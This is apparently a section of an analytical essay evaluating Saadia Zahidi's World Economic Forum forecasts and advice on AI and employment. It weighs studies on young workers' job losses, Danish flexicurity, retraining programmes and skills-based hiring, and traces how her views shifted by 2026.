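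Young workers have fared worse. Erik Brynjolfsson, the economist who had joined Zahidi's Davos session in January 2024, published *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* with Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen in August 2025. Using American payroll records from ADP, they found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. Employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

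The losses were concentrated where people use AI mainly to automate tasks, and employment held up where they use it mainly to augment their own work. Zahidi's distinction was therefore useful, but her expectation that augmentation would dominate looks too reassuring for people starting their careers. Higher interest rates and earlier overhiring in technology could explain some of the fall. The economists tried to remove such effects by comparing workers within the same company, and the pattern remained. I put more weight on this result than on any of the WEF's totals, though it covers one country and a few years.

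A second American study points to the likely mechanism. Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger, in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), found that companies adopting generative AI reduced their junior staff relative to other companies, mostly by hiring fewer people. Because this doesn't require dismissals, it can go on for some time before it shows up in layoffs or the unemployment rate. *In the age of AI, are human connections the new hiring advantage?* (2026), by World Economic Forum staff, also describes "a narrower path into employment" for young workers.

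The WEF's job forecasts are not designed to measure a fall in graduate hiring, because they estimate how many people will work in each occupation. A company that keeps its experienced programmers but stops recruiting graduates may report only a small decline.

Coursera's Jeff Maggioncalda, speaking on the same podcast as Zahidi in 2023, argued that such surveys also miss the speed of change. He said the forecast that 44% of workers' skills would be disrupted within five years "might be underestimating the actual impact", and described how much ChatGPT had improved in a few months. He had a commercial interest in raising alarm, but his point about timing was sound, because companies had answered the survey before they could see those improvements. Jyotishi (2026) reported in *To build an AI-ready workforce, look beyond traditional universities* that 16 Nobel laureates and over 200 economists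 and AI researchers had more recently signed an open letter urging policymakers to give AI's economic impact more attention.

So far, employers have expected too much automation too soon. That is a good reason to doubt forecasts of mass unemployment within a year or two, but it is less useful for predicting employment in 2032. Employers made those errors when software could do only a narrow range of office tasks, and the Danish study measured the chatbots of 2023 and 2024. Companies can now give AI agents whole pieces of work, including much of the programming that employers in 2023 still counted among their safer jobs.

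## What did she want governments, employers and workers to do?

Zahidi's advice about jobs was mostly about training. She first set it out fully in a May 2023 World Economic Forum article, *The future of jobs in the age of AI, sustainability and deglobalization*. She wrote that adapting could not fall "on individual learners and workers alone", and gave governments the longest list of duties. She wanted them to regulate new technologies for safety, fund safety nets, care and job centres, and invest heavily in training.

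### Denmark's system

On PBS's Amanpour and Company that month, Zahidi said governments would have to invest much more in reskilling (training for a different job) and upskilling (training to do the present job better). She named Denmark as a country that had long combined this training with income support for people between jobs and job centres that help them find new work. She thought training would not be enough without the other two.

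Economists call the Danish arrangement flexicurity. Workers can join an unemployment insurance fund, which pays up to 90% of their previous earnings for up to two years, though a cap means an average earner gets much less. In return, recipients must look for work, meet advisers regularly and take part in training or work placements when the authorities require it.

Zahidi did not mention that Danish employers can dismiss people fairly easily, which economists usually count as a pillar of the Danish system alongside the benefits and the help with finding work. The omission matters because she was also urging employers to avoid layoffs, while Danes accept many layoffs and try to make each one less harmful.

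The system is expensive. According to OECD figures, Denmark spent around 2% of GDP in the late 2010s on active programmes such as training, job-search help and subsidised work, compared with about 0.1% in the United States. Including unemployment benefits, the Danish total was close to 3%. Much of the active spending goes on supported jobs for people with a reduced capacity to work, so retraining alone costs considerably less.

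Evaluations of the Danish programmes are fairly encouraging, with one important exception. Brian Krogh Graversen and Jan van Ours, in *How to Help Unemployed Find Jobs Quickly* (2008), studied an experiment in which the authorities randomly assigned about half of the newly unemployed in two counties to early, frequent meetings and compulsory activities. The median spell of unemployment was 11.5 weeks in this group and 14 weeks in the control group. But Pieter Gautier and colleagues, in *Estimating Equilibrium Effects of Job Search Assistance* (2018), found that other jobseekers in the same counties took longer to find work during the experiment than similar people elsewhere, apparently because some participants got to the vacancies first. Their model implied that extending the programme nationwide would do more harm than good.

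That experiment mainly tested meetings with advisers. For training, the best Danish evidence is probably *What Works for the Unemployed?* (2023), by Anders Humlum, Jakob Munch and Mette Rasmussen. They compared jobseekers who were assigned more or less at random to different caseworkers, some of whom send many more people to courses than others. Classroom training raised employment by 25% two years after the job loss, largely by helping people change occupation. The gains were larger for people whose old jobs were exposed to offshoring, which is encouraging if AI displaces workers in a similar way.

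Danish politicians have been less satisfied with the job centres than Zahidi was. In 2025 the government and several other parties agreed to cut spending on the system and end the legal requirement for municipalities to run the centres.

### Retraining workers before laying them off

Zahidi argued that retraining workers would save employers money. She told PBS that many companies had dismissed service workers during the pandemic and then struggled to replace them. Keeping these workers, she said, would have been cheaper in the long run. She added that most companies expected "relatively high returns" on training within a year, so retraining was better than a layoff "in most cases".

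The survey supports "most" but not "relatively high". In the World Economic Forum's 2023 jobs report, just under two-thirds of employers expected a return on their investment within a year, but this finding covers only how soon they expected it. The return also did not have to be financial. An excerpt in Job Market Monitor's *The WEF's 2023 Future of Jobs Report* (2023) shows that it could be happier workers or easier moves between roles, as well as higher productivity.

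These were expectations, and employers were slightly less confident than in 2020. Companies expected a quarter of their training programmes to last less than a month, and a quick return on a short software course is weak evidence of the cost of retraining a bank teller as a data analyst.

The result also doesn't compare retraining with dismissal. *Towards a Reskilling Revolution* (2019), by the WEF and Boston Consulting Group, came closer to that comparison. It estimated that American companies acting alone could profitably retrain only about 25% of the workers whose jobs technology was likely to eliminate. The share rose to 45% if companies pooled their efforts, and to 77% if the government did the retraining, because it also gains taxes and saves on benefits. These estimates rest on many assumptions, but they suggest that Zahidi's "in most cases" was too optimistic for workers who need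 a new occupation. They are also a better argument for public funding than the one she gave on PBS.

Employers seem to want that funding. In the 2025 edition, the World Economic Forum reported that 55% saw public money for training as a promising way to improve their access to talent. It also reported that 85% planned to upskill their staff, 70% planned to hire people with new skills, and 41% expected to cut staff whose skills had become obsolete. Many companies evidently plan to train some workers and replace others.

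The newest survey's question about returns is stricter because it mentions costs. According to the World Economic Forum, only 14% of employers expect the benefits of training to outweigh its costs within three months. Gibson reported that over half expect this to take at least six months. Zahidi's one-year figure could still be roughly right for ordinary upskilling.

### Hiring by skills

Zahidi wanted companies to take a skills-first approach to hiring, promotion and retention. Skills-first hiring means choosing people for skills they can demonstrate, for example in a work sample or a test, instead of for their degrees or past employers. On the World Economic Forum podcast in May 2023, she said this approach would also help companies direct training to the people who needed it. She told PBS that it created more opportunity for women, minorities and people without degrees, and that this was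 "starting to show up in some of the data".

She did not say which data. LinkedIn estimated in 2023 that, in occupations where women are scarce, searching for candidates by skills would enlarge the pool of women 24% more than the pool of men. The reasoning is that many women have gained the relevant skills in jobs with other titles. But the estimate only covers who could be considered, and employers may still hire the same people as before.

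Evidence on actual hiring is weaker. In *Skills-Based Hiring* (2024), Matt Sigelman, Joseph Fuller and Alex Martin followed American companies that had removed degree requirements. Many had changed little besides their job advertisements, and the share of new workers without degrees in the affected roles rose by only about 3.5 percentage points. The researchers estimated that the change had helped fewer than one in 700 of the people hired the year before.

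The claim about minorities also depends on how employers measure skill, since groups with worse schooling may score lower on a test. David Autor and David Scarborough examined this in *Does Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?* (2008), using a retail chain that introduced a computerised personality test in over 1,300 stores. Minority applicants scored lower on average, but the stores hired about as many of them as before, and new employees stayed about 10% longer. Managers' informal judgments probably already reflected much of what the test measured. The results suggest that testing need not harm minority applicants, but they aren't evidence that it gets many more of them hired.

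In the WEF's 2023 survey, only 7% of employers thought that removing degree requirements and hiring by skills would help them find more talent. Tilo (2026) reported in *1 in 7 workers at risk despite 89m net jobs gain* that the share of employers who consider degrees relevant for assessing skills had fallen to 23%, about half the 2023 level. The share was still 43% in the 2025 edition, so a change in the question may explain some of the drop.

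The share of employers using work experience to assess candidates, the other signal Zahidi wanted them to rely on less, rose from 71% in the 2023 edition to 81% in the 2025 edition. In 2023, Jeff Maggioncalda of Coursera had asked how an employer could observe a person's skills without a degree, another credential or a work history. Dropping a degree requirement doesn't help beginners if the company still asks for three years' experience.

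### What workers should learn, and whether retraining pays

Zahidi recommended that young people develop three sets of skills, whatever subject they study: technological literacy, analytical and creative thinking, and leadership and social influence. Her advice follows what employers told the WEF and has aged reasonably well. AI literacy now ranks first among the core skills employers name, but seven of the top ten are non-technical. The advice is also so general that nearly any student could claim to be following it, and it doesn't help a displaced cashier choose which job to train for.

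Workers are less keen on training than employers assume. In an ADP study for the 2025 jobs report, they ranked it seventh among reasons to stay in a job, with working hours first.

Retraining helps on average, though the gains are modest and usually take time. In *What Works?* (2018), David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber combined over 200 evaluations of employment programmes and found that training raised participants' chance of having a job by about 2 percentage points in the first year and nearly 7 points after that.

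Results vary widely between programmes around that average. In a randomised study of the main American public programme, *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (2017), Kenneth Fortson and colleagues found that access to funded training had not raised earnings after 30 months. Many people in the comparison group had found training elsewhere, which would have made an effect harder to detect. In *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022), Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomised trials of more selective programmes, which screen applicants, train them for jobs that local employers need to fill, and support them along the way. Earnings rose by a little over a tenth to more than a third. Because applicants were screened, the results may not apply to everyone who loses a job.

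Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) is more informative about displaced workers. He studied an American scheme that offers retraining and longer unemployment benefits to people who lose their jobs to foreign trade, similar to the combination Zahidi praised in Denmark. Some government investigators approve many more applications than others, so he could compare similar workers who did and didn't get help. Those who got it gave up about $10,000 in income while training, but after ten years had earned about $50,000 more in total. By then they were no longer earning more per year than the others, which supports Zahidi's view that people will need to keep learning throughout their careers.

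Hyman and three colleagues later studied AI directly in *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025), using records of 1.6 million periods of job training in the United States from 2012 to 2023. Workers from AI-exposed occupations gained from training, though about 25% less than others. Those who aimed for AI-intensive jobs gained 29% less than those who chose more general training. The study matched similar workers instead of using random assignment, and most of its data predate ChatGPT, so it deserves less weight. Still, it is a reason to doubt that displaced office workers should all train for AI jobs.

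Critics object that training cannot help if there are too few jobs. Gordon Lafer argued in *The Job Training Charade* (2002) that American politicians had promoted training instead of creating decent jobs, which made unemployment look like the worker's fault. Trade unionists raise a related worry about AI. Christy Hoffman, who leads the union federation UNI Global Union, said that selling AI as a productivity tool "often means doing more with fewer workers", according to DZRH's *Jobs, jobs, jobs the AI mantra in Davos*. If she is right, retrained workers may be competing for fewer and fewer jobs.

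Zahidi answers the complaint about blame fairly well, since she asked governments and employers to bear much of the cost. Card and colleagues partly answer the one about scarce jobs, because they found that programmes tended to work better when unemployment was high. But most such studies compare participants with non-participants and miss any jobs that one group takes from the other. In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2013), Bruno Crépon and colleagues varied the share of young jobseekers receiving placement help across 235 French labour markets. They found that participants gained partly at the expense of others, mainly where jobs were scarce. Training can do more than placement help if it fills posts that would otherwise stay empty, but it can't make up for a general lack of demand for workers.

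### How her message had changed by 2026

In her second Time essay, *The Real Economics of AI and Jobs*, published on 23 January 2026, Zahidi still expected job creation to exceed job losses in the near term and called for lifelong learning and better job centres, but she gave much more space to forces other than technology (Zahidi, 2026). She argued that trade and investment could affect jobs as much as AI, and cited an estimated 64,000 factory jobs lost in the Mexican border city of Ciudad Juárez between 2023 and 2025 as tariff uncertainty reduced trade. Ageing countries that restrict immigration would have a stronger reason to automate, as Japan was already doing with robots for eldercare. In developing countries, 1.2 billion young people would enter the workforce within a decade, and she wanted governments there to finance small businesses and freelancing.

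Her 2023 article had deglobalisation in its title, so trade was not an entirely new topic for her. Her points about migration and entrepreneurship were newer. She had almost stopped mentioning the green transition, which she had described on PBS as a bright spot for jobs.

She also changed her position on public spending. In 2023 she wanted governments to make "major investments" in training. In the 2026 essay she wrote that reforming lifelong learning "need not further draw down on stretched fiscal capacity", because governments could spend existing funds better. She still praised the Nordic countries, along with Singapore and Brazil, but she no longer mentioned income support, which she had earlier called one of the three parts that made Denmark's system work. Paying people while they retrain is expensive, though better data and closer links with universities may well be cheap.

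The World Economic Forum's transcript of her interview with Ravi Kumar, chief executive of the technology services company Cognizant, is undated. The episode list for the Forum's podcast, *Radio Davos*, gives 27 August, and Kumar refers to a survey from early 2026, so the year must be 2026. Zahidi was still introduced as head of the Centre for the New Economy and Society, so any handover to Sriram Gutta probably came later.

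In the interview, she told the World Economic Forum that at least 11% of the world's workforce would need help moving to "probably an adjacent industry, if not a wholly different industry". The figure comes from the 2025 jobs report, where it was employers' estimate of the share of workers who would need training but were unlikely to get it. That estimate, now 14%, doesn't show how many people will have to change industry.

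She also said that for about ten years, 60% to 70% of business leaders had named a lack of skilled entry-level workers as a major obstacle. The jobs reports give similar percentages, 60% in 2023 and 63% in 2025, but for skills gaps at every level of the labour market, so an employer who can't find experienced engineers but turns graduates away would also be counted. She proposed bringing employers into universities, starting with a WEF project on digital apprenticeships in five industries. This could help graduates who lack practical skills, but it would do much less for those who can't find work because companies have stopped hiring juniors.

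She cited new estimates that a basic understanding of AI and big data takes roughly 30 hours of study, and proficiency about 137. The estimates came from research with Cognizant, which has an interest in companies adopting AI, and they don't show whether anyone gets a better job after the training. She also said AI was making training cheaper and easier to tailor to each person.

Kumar proposed temporarily taxing "digital labour" that eliminates tasks, to soften the move from old jobs to new ones. Zahidi mentioned his idea as one way to pay for retraining, but did not endorse it. She said that OECD countries spend only about 0.11% of GDP on learning after university, while many large companies spend thousands per employee. She thought the system had enough money but needed better links to universities and community colleges, which could train large numbers of people. She wanted governments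 to give companies incentives to work with these institutions. That might work for people who already have a large employer, but a company has little reason to pay for training someone who has just lost a job unless it plans to hire them.
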